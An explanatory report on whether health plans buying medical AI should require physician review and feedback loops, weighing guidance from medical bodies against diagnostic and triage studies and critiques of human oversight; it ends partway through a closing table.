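# Physician Review and Feedback Loops as a Condition for Buying Medical AI

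## What the requirement is and where it comes from

Physician review, as a condition for buying medical AI, is a requirement that a health plan sets for a vendor. A licensed physician must examine the AI's output and be able to change or stop it, and the physician's corrections must lead to changes in the product. A health plan here means an insurer, or an employer that pays for its workers' care out of its own funds; its members are the people it covers. Medical AI means AI software whose output influences an individual's triage, diagnosis or treatment. The second part of the requirement is usually called a feedback loop, the process by which corrections, incidents and patient outcomes lead to a change in the AI or its use, and to a check that the change worked.

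The requirement rests on the principle that AI should augment clinicians' judgment, not replace clinicians. Medical associations and health-AI coalitions have repeated this principle since 2018, but most of them word it loosely. A buyer needs a clause specific enough to judge whether a vendor meets it. One of the few explicit attempts to write such a clause for health plans came from a company that sells physician-supervised AI.

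### Who buys medical AI, and for what

Some health plans buy an assistant from a vendor. Lumeris (2026), a health technology company, announced in June that a Medicare Advantage plan (a private plan that provides Medicare benefits) was already using the symptom checker in Tom, Lumeris's assistant. Other insurers offer an assistant under their own brand, as Oscar did with Oswell, a health agent for its members. When UnitedHealthcare introduced its assistant, Avery, in March 2026, about 6.5 million members of employer-sponsored plans could use it, and the company planned to reach 20.5 million people by the end of the year.

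The need for physician review depends on what the software does. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. Tom does part of this work by giving the care team a summary and a suggested priority after a member describes symptoms. Diagnosis means working out what may be wrong. Amazon offers patients of One Medical, its primary care business, an assistant that explains lab results using the patient's history. An assistant that links a member's tiredness to a low iron result is doing diagnostic work, even if it carries a disclaimer. Treatment means deciding what to do about the problem, and Amazon's assistant plays a part in this too, since patients can renew medications through it.

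One conversation can pass through all of these functions in a few minutes, so a plan that classifies the whole product as "a navigation tool" will miss the moments that carry clinical risk. Avery, for example, mostly handles benefits, cost estimates, ID cards and claim status, where the member loses money or time if it makes a mistake. But it also presents care options, and a member who asks it where to go with a bad headache is asking a triage question. Coverage determinations, in which a plan decides whether to pay for a service, are separate and have their own rules.

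### From "augmented intelligence" to the Joint Commission

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, adopted its first policy on AI in June 2018, using the term "augmented intelligence." The term reflects "the enhanced capabilities of human clinical decision-making" when combined with computational methods, according to a May 2018 report quoted in Becker's Hospital Review (*Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*). In the AMA's press release, *AMA passes first policy recommendations on augmented intelligence*, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with "an irreplaceable human clinician" can outperform either alone. His claim expresses a value, but it also predicts performance, so evidence could contradict it.

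The 2018 policy is milder than its reputation. The American Medical Association's *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019) lists the 2018 and 2019 policies side by side. The 2018 list covers the quality of the tools (user-centered design, transparency, reproducibility, bias and privacy) and includes no objection to replacing anyone. That objection appeared in the policy's background report, and delegates made it policy a year later, when they called for AI designed "to enhance human intelligence and the patient-physician relationship rather than replace it".

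The same 2019 policy set conditions for payment. The delegates wanted insurers to pay for clinical AI only if it had clinical validation and high-quality evidence, and if it fitted the way physicians already make decisions. They also wanted payment policy to "seek end-user feedback to support iterative product improvement", and they opposed paying for systems under gag clauses, which stop users from disclosing flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients. This comes fairly close to making a feedback loop a condition of purchase, though the delegates were thinking mostly of tools that physicians use and for which an insurer reimburses the practice.

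The next link is the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit that clinicians founded to build consensus on trustworthy health AI. By June 2025, CHAI had 3,000 member organizations, including health systems, patient advocates, technology companies, and start-ups (Joint Commission, 2025). Five groups worked for about a year on CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2024), meeting weekly from April 2023, and CHAI released a draft for public comment in June 2024.

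In the guide's introduction, the coalition wrote that in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, keeping a human involved in decisions that AI supports is "generally preferable, and for many applications a requirement". This is the passage that matters for physician review, but it does not use the word "physician". A nurse or a pharmacist would satisfy it and, read literally, so would the patient. "Generally preferable" also allows exceptions, and the passage does not list the applications that require human involvement. The word "augment" appears a paragraph later, in a list of what AI techniques can do for medicine, alongside streamlining workflows and decreasing workloads.

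Much of what a health plan buys also falls outside the guide's scope. The coalition excluded direct-to-consumer AI because its example cases are all set within clinical systems. It included one case from the payer's side, prior authorization (a plan's advance approval of a service), and wrote that a fuller treatment of AI in health plans would need further work. The guide is firmer on accountability, recommending that organizations name who is accountable for what, whom users should contact with a concern, and who will then act. It therefore gives a plan more support for requiring a feedback loop than for requiring physician review.

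In June 2025 CHAI joined forces with the Joint Commission, the oldest and largest body that accredits healthcare organizations in the United States. The Joint Commission dates from 1951 and evaluates more than 23,000 organizations and programs. On 17 September 2025 the two published the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Coalition for Health AI (2025) presented as internal governance for US health systems. It has seven elements:

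- policies and governance structures
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security and limits on data use
- ongoing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

Hospitals can ignore the recommendations without penalty. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes them as voluntary and non-binding, but says accreditors and regulators may come to look for something similar. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification on the same subject.

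The two organizations warned that overreliance on AI could diminish human judgment, and they want judgment and tools to complement each other. None of the seven elements requires a physician to review an AI output. Their advice on buying is more concrete. A healthcare organization should ask the vendor how it tested the tool for its intended use, how it evaluated bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the local population. The organization should also set up ways to learn about changes to the model and to report problems on site to the vendor.

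### A vendor's reading of the guide

Counsel Health draws a rule for health plans from this material in its blog post *What CHAI’s guidelines reveal about where medical AI governance is heading*. The company wrote that CHAI's emphasis on augmentation translates into a "practical procurement standard" for health plans, which requires "defined physician oversight and feedback loops" to check medical AI's work wherever it bears on triage, diagnosis or treatment.

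The requirement differs considerably from CHAI's own sentence. CHAI called human involvement preferable in general and required in many applications, while Counsel's summary says a human should remain involved in all care decision-making. The requirement also specifies a physician where CHAI referred to a human, and it restricts what health plans may buy, although CHAI's guide left health plans largely to future work. Counsel also uses the guide to argue that consumer AI tools fall short of what CHAI expects, even though CHAI had placed direct-to-consumer products outside the guide's scope.

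Counsel Health has a commercial interest in this requirement, because a purchasing standard that demands physician oversight would disqualify rivals that have no physicians. Its sales page for health plans, *Responsible medical AI for the next era of care*, offers a product that "combines the speed of AI with physician oversight", and the blog post ends by inviting readers to get in touch about that product.

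The standard may still be sound, and Counsel Health's reasons for it can be judged on their merits. Without an accountable clinician, it argues, a plan faces unclear liability. An AI model can also miss an emergency or send members to care they don't need, and it may have only what the member typed to work from. But a medical director who writes "as CHAI requires" above a physician-review clause is relying on a vendor's paraphrase, which a competing vendor's lawyer could challenge.

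### Whether anyone independent asks for the same thing

The closest match from a body that sells no AI is the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, which the World Medical Association, an international federation of national medical associations, adopted in Porto in October 2025. The statement defines "physician-in-the-loop" to mean that a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect clinical care. This wording rules out counting a patient as the human involved, which CHAI's sentence allows. The association addressed the statement to payers as well as to physicians and developers, and asked for continuous monitoring, feedback mechanisms and a way to track AI recommendations against final clinical decisions.

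The World Medical Association's definition is stricter than Counsel's standard in one respect. Counsel asks for "defined" oversight, which could mean that physicians read a sample of conversations at the end of the month. The association's definition amounts to review before release, in which a physician approves each output before it reaches the patient. In the preamble, however, the association accepted that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, provided that humans remain accountable. It is also an organization of doctors, with a stake in keeping doctors central. When it spoke alongside dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists at the 79th World Health Assembly, it asked that AI support the relationship between the patient and the "health professional", a wider category than physicians.

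In June 2026, American Medical Association (AMA) delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous AI in diagnostics, prescriptions and care management to work within the physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician" (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The AMA's accompanying release, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, describes AI as an assistive tool and rejects its use as an autonomous decision-maker.

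Four months later the AMA took a more flexible position in a framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) in clinical work. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its central principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". On this view, oversight can change as the evidence does. The framework is not binding, but it gives a vendor with good data an argument for lighter review, and it gives a plan a reason to specify in the contract, from the start, the conditions for changing the review. In November the AMA took a firmer position again with *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* and a new policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license.

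A health plan can cite the World Medical Association for physician review, and the Joint Commission and CHAI for feedback channels with vendors. No independent body appears to have combined the two into a purchasing standard for health plans. A plan that adopts such a standard is setting its own policy and should be ready to defend it on the merits.

### Why a health plan is a different kind of buyer

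Most of this guidance assumes a hospital or clinic setting. CHAI's example cases include reading mammograms and predicting asthma attacks from children's health records. In both, the AI's output goes to a clinician who is already looking after the patient. The hospital already pays that clinician, so it doesn't have to find a reviewer, though it may have to worry about whether the clinician is attentive.

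The AMA refers to the direction of the treating physician, but a plan that buys a member-facing assistant may have nobody in that role. For example, a member describes chest tightness at eleven at night, gets an answer on their phone, and acts on it or goes to bed. The member may well have a primary care physician, but that physician will not know that the conversation took place. The plan's medical director is a physician but is not treating the member.

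The language of augmentation doesn't help a buyer spot the problem either, because vendors have adopted it. Lumeris writes that its symptom checker complements clinical workflows and does not replace them. Amazon describes its assistant as a complement to the relationship between patients and their providers. At both companies, clinicians do receive what the AI passes on. Tom's summaries go to care teams, and Amazon's assistant connects patients to One Medical staff by message, video or appointment. But a vendor could use the same words for an assistant that passes nothing to a clinician, reasoning that members will eventually see their own doctors.

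"Physician involvement" is just as broad a term. Oscar's *Introducing Oswell* reports that the insurer tested its agent before launch on a physician-audited dataset that included cases on emergency escalation, suicidality and warning symptoms. That testing is useful, but it doesn't show whether any physician reviews real members' conversations after launch.

Feedback has the same gap. The Coalition for Health AI makes the end user responsible for reporting risks and concerns. In a hospital, the end user is often a nurse or doctor who can recognize a bad recommendation. A health plan member is less able to recognize one. A member who follows advice to rest at home may never learn that it was wrong, or may learn it in an emergency department whose staff have no way to report it to the plan's vendor. The plan may receive a claim for that visit weeks later, but the vendor can't learn from the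 claim unless somebody matches it to the conversation.

For these reasons, a plan has to buy the review together with the software. It needs physicians' time, a way to get the right conversations to them, and the authority for them to contact a member who was given wrong advice. If the contract doesn't cover these points, the plan can only hope that someone else is reviewing the conversations.

### A hypothetical plan

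From here on, this report uses one invented plan to show the size of the task in numbers. All of the plan's figures are assumptions, chosen as round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. They do not estimate the performance of any real product.

| Assumption | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 500,000 | |
| Conversations with the assistant per year | 100,000 | one for every five members |
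| Conversations that are true emergencies | 2,000 | 2% of conversations |
| Emergencies that the assistant undertriages | 200 | 10% of emergencies, 0.2% of conversations |

Undertriage means sending someone to a less urgent level of care than their condition needs. Overtriage is the opposite error, and the figures don't show how often it happens. The 200 cases of wrong advice won't all lead to injuries, because some of these members will ignore the assistant and go to the hospital, and some will get worse slowly enough to be safe.

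The two percentages in the last row describe the same errors, and a vendor could truthfully say either that the assistant recognizes 90% of emergencies or that 99.8% of conversations contain no missed emergency. The second figure sounds far better because it includes the many conversations that were never emergencies. The 200 undertriaged emergencies come to about four a week among more than 1,900 conversations, so a physician who picked conversations at random would read about 500 for each one found.

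## Why guidance wants a physician involved, and how well the reasons hold

Guidance on medical AI often recommends involving a clinician without specifying what the clinician should do. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Law that institutions should first decide what they expect the human to do, since explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different task from checking its accuracy.

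The arguments for physician involvement describe four jobs a physician might do: catch the AI's errors, contribute information about the patient that the AI doesn't have, help the patient choose when several courses are reasonable, and answer for the result. A doctor who approves transcripts from a queue could catch errors but has little chance of contributing new information or helping the patient choose. A plan that simply writes "physician oversight" into a contract may therefore get only one of these jobs when it believes it has bought all four.

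### Catching errors

Review catches errors only if the physician knows better than the AI in some cases where the AI is wrong. A buyer can no longer assume this for diagnosis from written records.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. The paper began as a preprint, and the journal Science published it on 30 April 2026, according to Smithsonian Magazine. An early version of o1 included the correct diagnosis among its suggestions in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and listed it first in 52%.

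The researchers then compared the model with two attending physicians on 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. Each suggested diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit, and two other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing which came from the AI. The table shows the share of patients for whom the model and each physician found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

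| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The figures in the published version are slightly different, at 67% for the model and 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

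The model leads the better physician by about nine patients at triage and three at admission. The paper also notes that emergency decisions often depend less on the name of the disease than on urgency, where to send the patient and what to do at once. On a separate set of teaching cases, the model did not list significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses from the first presentation than the physicians did, and this measure is closer to what a plan worries about.

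Microsoft's diagnostic system, which asks questions and orders tests one step at a time, had a wider lead. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 journal cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, against 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials. The cases were simulations built from records, with no live patients, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*.

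A buyer cares more about how the physician and the AI perform together. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those with conventional resources 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a second trial tested 92 physicians on managing patients, and GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

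Better design has since closed much of the gap. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 built to set the physician's analysis beside its own and criticize both. The 70 physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either combination. The trial therefore showed clearly that the AI improved physicians' scores, but not that adding a physician improved on the AI alone. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

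In rare-disease cases, physicians using AI did better than unaided physicians but worse than the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports that the AI alone succeeded fully, from start to finish, in 21.3% of cases, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for physicians unaided. Across the wider literature, *AI Consilium* (2026) finds that clinicians with AI assistance did better on average than those without it on several diagnostic outcomes, though the effects vary and the risk of bias is substantial.

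Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors concluded in JAMA in August 2026 that physician oversight would harm patients where the AI is better than the physician. They relied on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI working together did better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the two causes they suggest: experts tend to reject algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and physicians who rely on AI lose the skill they need to check it.

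Their commercial interests are opposed to Counsel Health's. One author runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulated tasks, and that they make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

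Most of these experiments also tested a different task from review. The physician had to produce an answer with AI as an aid, while a plan's reviewer decides whether to approve a finished answer. A reviewer who is a worse diagnostician than the AI on average can still be worth having, provided that the two make different mistakes and the reviewer seldom overturns a correct answer.

The condition is easy to write down. Let *m* be the share of emergencies that the AI misses, *c* the share of those misses that the reviewer catches, and *d* the share of correctly recognized emergencies that the reviewer wrongly downgrades. Review before release lowers the number of missed emergencies only if

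*c* × *m* > *d* × (1 − *m*).

For the hypothetical plan with 2,000 emergencies a year, we assume a reviewer catches 60% of the AI's misses and wrongly downgrades 2% of the emergencies the AI got right.

| | AI misses 10% | AI misses 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the AI misses | 200 | 40 |
| Misses the reviewer catches | 120 | 24 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 36 | 39 |
| Missed emergencies after review | 116 | 55 |

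The same reviewer prevents 84 missed emergencies in the first column and adds 15 in the second. A better AI leaves the reviewer fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change, which may explain the pattern in the meta-analysis. A simple remedy is to let a reviewer raise the urgency alone but require a second physician's agreement to lower it. This brings *d* close to zero, with some extra overtriage.

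Few studies measure *c* and *d* in ordinary practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) comes closest. It followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. When they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. This is not an error rate, because a clot can clear with treatment and not every patient returns for a scan, but a good many of those overrides look doubtful. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so a plan could learn little about its vendor's reviewers from a general figure for physician review.

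Physicians can filter an AI's advice well, but it can also mislead them. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), the nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time unaided and 70.0% after reading the AI's recommendations, with very few harmful changes. One rejected the AI's suggestion to start a thyroid drug before the confirmatory test. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, test for this problem directly.

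The effects may be small with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, where clinical officers worked with or without AI assistance. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI assistance and 2.0% in the group without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. When treatment fails for so few patients, even a useful check will rarely change the outcome.

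### Triage when no clinician is present

Most of the studies above concern diagnosis, with tidy records and a physician available. Members at home often ask instead whether to seek care at all. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was deciding whether to see a provider.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for such users in January 2026, saying it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each varied in 16 ways by changing the patient's race and sex, the obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency. ChatGPT Health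 undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department. It overtriaged 64.8% of the complaints a patient could have watched at home, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The headline figure of 51.6% comes from 64 responses to only four written cases. These covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health undertriaged none of 128 responses. It recognized the textbook emergencies, and its errors came in cases where the danger depends on how the illness is developing. In the asthma case, it noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, then explained it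 away.

The test format also affects the undertriage rate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 cases. The models undertriaged the four emergency cases 17% of the time in the original format, which made them pick one of four letters. When the cases were presented in a patient's words, the rate was 21% if the models had to answer with a letter and 50% if they could reply freely.

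All of those free-text errors were advice to see someone the same day, which ranks below an emergency on the four-level scale. Most free-text answers also made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report back, but patients can't reply in a single-message test. The team could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so these results don't clear that product. They do mean that the plan's medical director has to decide whether "get seen today" is an acceptable answer to a severe asthma attack before anyone can count a vendor's errors.

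A test of later chatbots found lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* analyzed 150 responses to respiratory questions from each of three chatbots. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each chatbot's 50 high-risk responses, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The hypothetical plan's 10% miss rate is therefore plausible, but the highest rate was nearly three times the lowest on the same questions, and any of these rates may change when the developer updates the model.

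Human triage is also imperfect. In a children's emergency department, nurses chose the same triage level as physicians for 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%, according to *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* Both models are now old. Because the study used the physicians' assessment as the standard, it can't measure how often physicians are wrong.

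The case for checking triage is nevertheless stronger than the case for checking diagnosis, because several products still miss a noticeable share of emergencies and a missed emergency can do harm within hours. But the plan can't rely on the AI to pick out the cases that need a physician. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies and rated their confidence as high in all of them. If a vendor sent physicians only the conversations in which the AI was unsure, they would see none of those 23 cases.

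### Supplying what the AI doesn't know

A chatbot has only what the member typed and any records the vendor has connected. Members leave out information and misapply even correct advice, as Ramaswamy and colleagues note from earlier studies with real users. A physician who knows the patient, or who can look at them, starts with more information.

Context affects the AI's accuracy a great deal, but unevenly. When Ramaswamy's team added vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings to the clear-cut cases, ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms over minor complaints. Undertriage of emergencies rose slightly, from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for a 27-year-old who described thoughts of taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line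 banner in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 versions with normal ones, although the blood tests had no bearing on the danger. Reassurance from family or friends also changed the advice in borderline cases, from 3.3% of responses without it to 13.3% with it.

Large amounts of data can also produce false alarms. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, gave ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch readings and got such a dire warning about his heart that he went to his cardiologist, who found him in excellent health. Hiltzik reports in *AI isn't ready to be your doctor yet* that the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed the same data and called the warning "baseless."

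Physicians still have an advantage over AI in tasks that require gathering information first. In 120 simulated telemedicine visits with live audio and video, in which doctors played the patients, Google DeepMind's AI trailed experienced physicians, according to The Decoder. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) describes a Mass General Brigham study of 21 models, which found them much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at the open-ended reasoning that comes before it.

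This seems to conflict with the Boston study, where the model's lead over physicians was greatest at triage, when the record contained the least information. But in that comparison, the model and the physicians worked from the same written record, and neither could ask the patient anything. A physician who sees only the transcript of a member's conversation is also limited to the text and adds no context. To add context, the physician has to open the member's medical record, phone the member, or arrange for someone to examine them.

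The vendor can also give the AI more of the context directly. Amazon's assistant already uses the patient's history, and a chatbot can ask follow-up questions. As products get better at both, the physician's advantage will narrow to what can only be learned by examining the patient or knowing them for a long time. The suicide-banner result is a reason not to assume that connecting the records has already narrowed it that far.

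### Weighing options with the patient

Some medical questions have no single right answer. In an essay that NDTV republished, Andrew Parsons, a University of Virginia physician who studies how doctors decide on care, describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the disease within 15 years whichever option they chose, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in those who waited.

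Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a known cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, a greater threat to his life than the cancer, and he saw radiation leave a friend diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring. Both decisions are right. Parsons writes that an AI can present the same options and statistics but lacks information about what a patient has been through and which risks he will accept.

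Test scores seem to contradict him. Brodeur and colleagues report that an early version of o1 scored a median of 86% on five cases about managing patients. On the same cases, physicians had scored 41% with GPT-4 and 34% with conventional resources. But allenlimd objects, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that the scoring scheme adds up points over 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model can get most of the points by listing everything, which a physician who gives a focused answer can't do. In real care, the patient undergoes those extra tests and the plan pays for them.

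Even a better scoring scheme would need correct answers to score against, and there are none for Marcus and Tomás. Where guidelines settle the choice, AI has done very well. Epocrates reports that in 159 simulated consultations, Google's AMIE system chose appropriate treatment 90% of the time, compared with 37% for primary care physicians. So this reason for involving a physician holds for choices that depend on the patient's preferences, but it is much weaker for choices such as an antibiotic dose.

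Parsons's example is also a poor argument for the kind of reviewer a vendor usually supplies. Tomás's doctor had looked after his heart for years. A contracted physician who reads his chat and approves the sentence "consider monitoring" knows no more about him than the AI does and never speaks to him. The example supports a conversation with a clinician, preferably the patient's own. It would take a trial to find out whether an AI could one day draw out a patient's preferences as well as a physician who doesn't know the patient, since Parsons's two cases don't settle that question.

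### Having someone who answers for the result

Parsons took the argument further with Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026. Rodman is a senior author of the o1 study, so ignorance of AI's accuracy or hostility to it can't explain his position. He and Parsons accept that AI matches or exceeds doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records.

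UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) presents the argument that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular person should run. Guidelines and trials describe the populations researchers studied, and many patients differ from them in their other illnesses, circumstances or goals. Departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine, but somebody has to answer for the departure. The article describes the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". On this view, an AI can't take on that role, however accurate it is, because it has nothing to lose.

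This argument combines two claims. One is a prediction that people weigh the options differently and better when they will have to answer for the result and expect to see the patient again. A trial could test that. The other is a moral claim, which no diagnostic score can refute, that a patient who comes to harm is owed a person who can explain the decision and bear the consequences.

One weakness of the prediction is that fear of blame can push a doctor toward the wrong decision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a benign cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's finding, the patient may have a needless procedure. Overriding it means extra documentation, a worried patient to reassure, and liability for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. The doctor is fully accountable and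 therefore has a strong incentive to order the biopsy.

Critics of the moral claim reply that the clinician may be the wrong person to blame. Toro-Tobon and his co-authors argue that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, use "liability sinks" to mean doctors who absorb the legal consequences of a system they didn't build.

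Parsons and Rodman offer part of an answer. They write that ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. A physician who clicks "approve" on hundreds of outputs a day fails that condition, and a contract that names this physician as the responsible party assigns blame without making anyone accountable. Accountability also doesn't require a physician to read every output, as the World Medical Association recognizes in its exception for well-defined tasks. A medical director who sets the rules for such tasks, sees the results and can switch the product off meets the condition better than a physician who approves outputs by the hundreds.

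### Bad review, or the wrong safeguard?

Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that governance of medical AI leaves too much to the individual clinician. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains how this happens. The US Food and Drug Administration sets standards for many products, but in its guidance it expects clinicians to review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment. Hospitals are supposed to test products locally, but those without the staff to do so rely on their clinicians. Both safeguards therefore depend on the same clinician, who may have little training in AI, is short of time, and tends to trust a machine that is usually right.

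The other critique, by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, appeared in The Lancet in June 2026. According to the summary reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), they argue that human oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. They give three reasons: AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale no earlier tool could; a lone reviewer who is supposed to be neutral will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once; and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously examining the output.

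Part of this is a complaint that institutions do review badly, most clearly by allowing too little time for it. If a physician spends 30 seconds on each of the hypothetical plan's 100,000 conversations, review takes 833 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job. At five minutes each, it takes 8,333 hours, or about four full-time physicians. A vendor could call either arrangement "100% physician-reviewed". Money, training and a narrower task would fix much of this. Price similarly advises, in the short term, giving clinicians clear and limited roles, training them, and monitoring how the human and the AI perform together. A dedicated reviewer with no patients waiting is already better placed than the clinicians he describes, but whether that reviewer catches more has to be tested.

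Other parts of the critique apply even if every reviewer is excellent. Price cites an algorithm that found pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings. A radiologist could not detect that problem by looking at one X-ray.

The same problem arises with bias. Suppose that half of the hypothetical plan's 2,000 emergencies concern women, and that the AI misses 120 of the women's emergencies and 80 of the men's. The miss rate is then 12% for women and 8% for men. A physician who reads conversations one at a time will never notice this serious disparity, but an analyst who has a year of outcomes sorted by sex will. Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors of this kind often go unnoticed, and that a health system that does notice them has no obvious way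 to share the information.

The critics disagree about what should replace the lone reviewer. In the long run, Price wants regulators and CHAI to test AI as a product that works with little clinical supervision, with experts auditing random samples afterwards, partly to improve access to care where specialists are scarce. The Lancet paper recommends that clinicians treat AI as one opinion among several in their deliberations, that communities have the authority to suspend a harmful system, and that liability move to the organizations that design and deploy it. The critics agree that institutions should carry more of the burden. A health plan is one of those institutions, so it can't fulfill its own duty by hiring a vendor's physicians.

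The two critiques rule out relying on physician review alone, so anyone who cites a physician's presence as evidence of safety has to show that it makes the product safer. But neither critique justifies dropping review from a triage product that still misses emergencies.

### What each reason asks of a buyer

| Reason for involving a physician | What the plan should require | What would not satisfy it |
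|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Measured rates, for the vendor's own reviewers, of wrong outputs caught and right outputs spoiled | The reviewers' credentials, or the share of outputs they open |
| Supplying context | Access to the member's record, and the means to call the member or arrange an examination | A physician who reads only the transcript |
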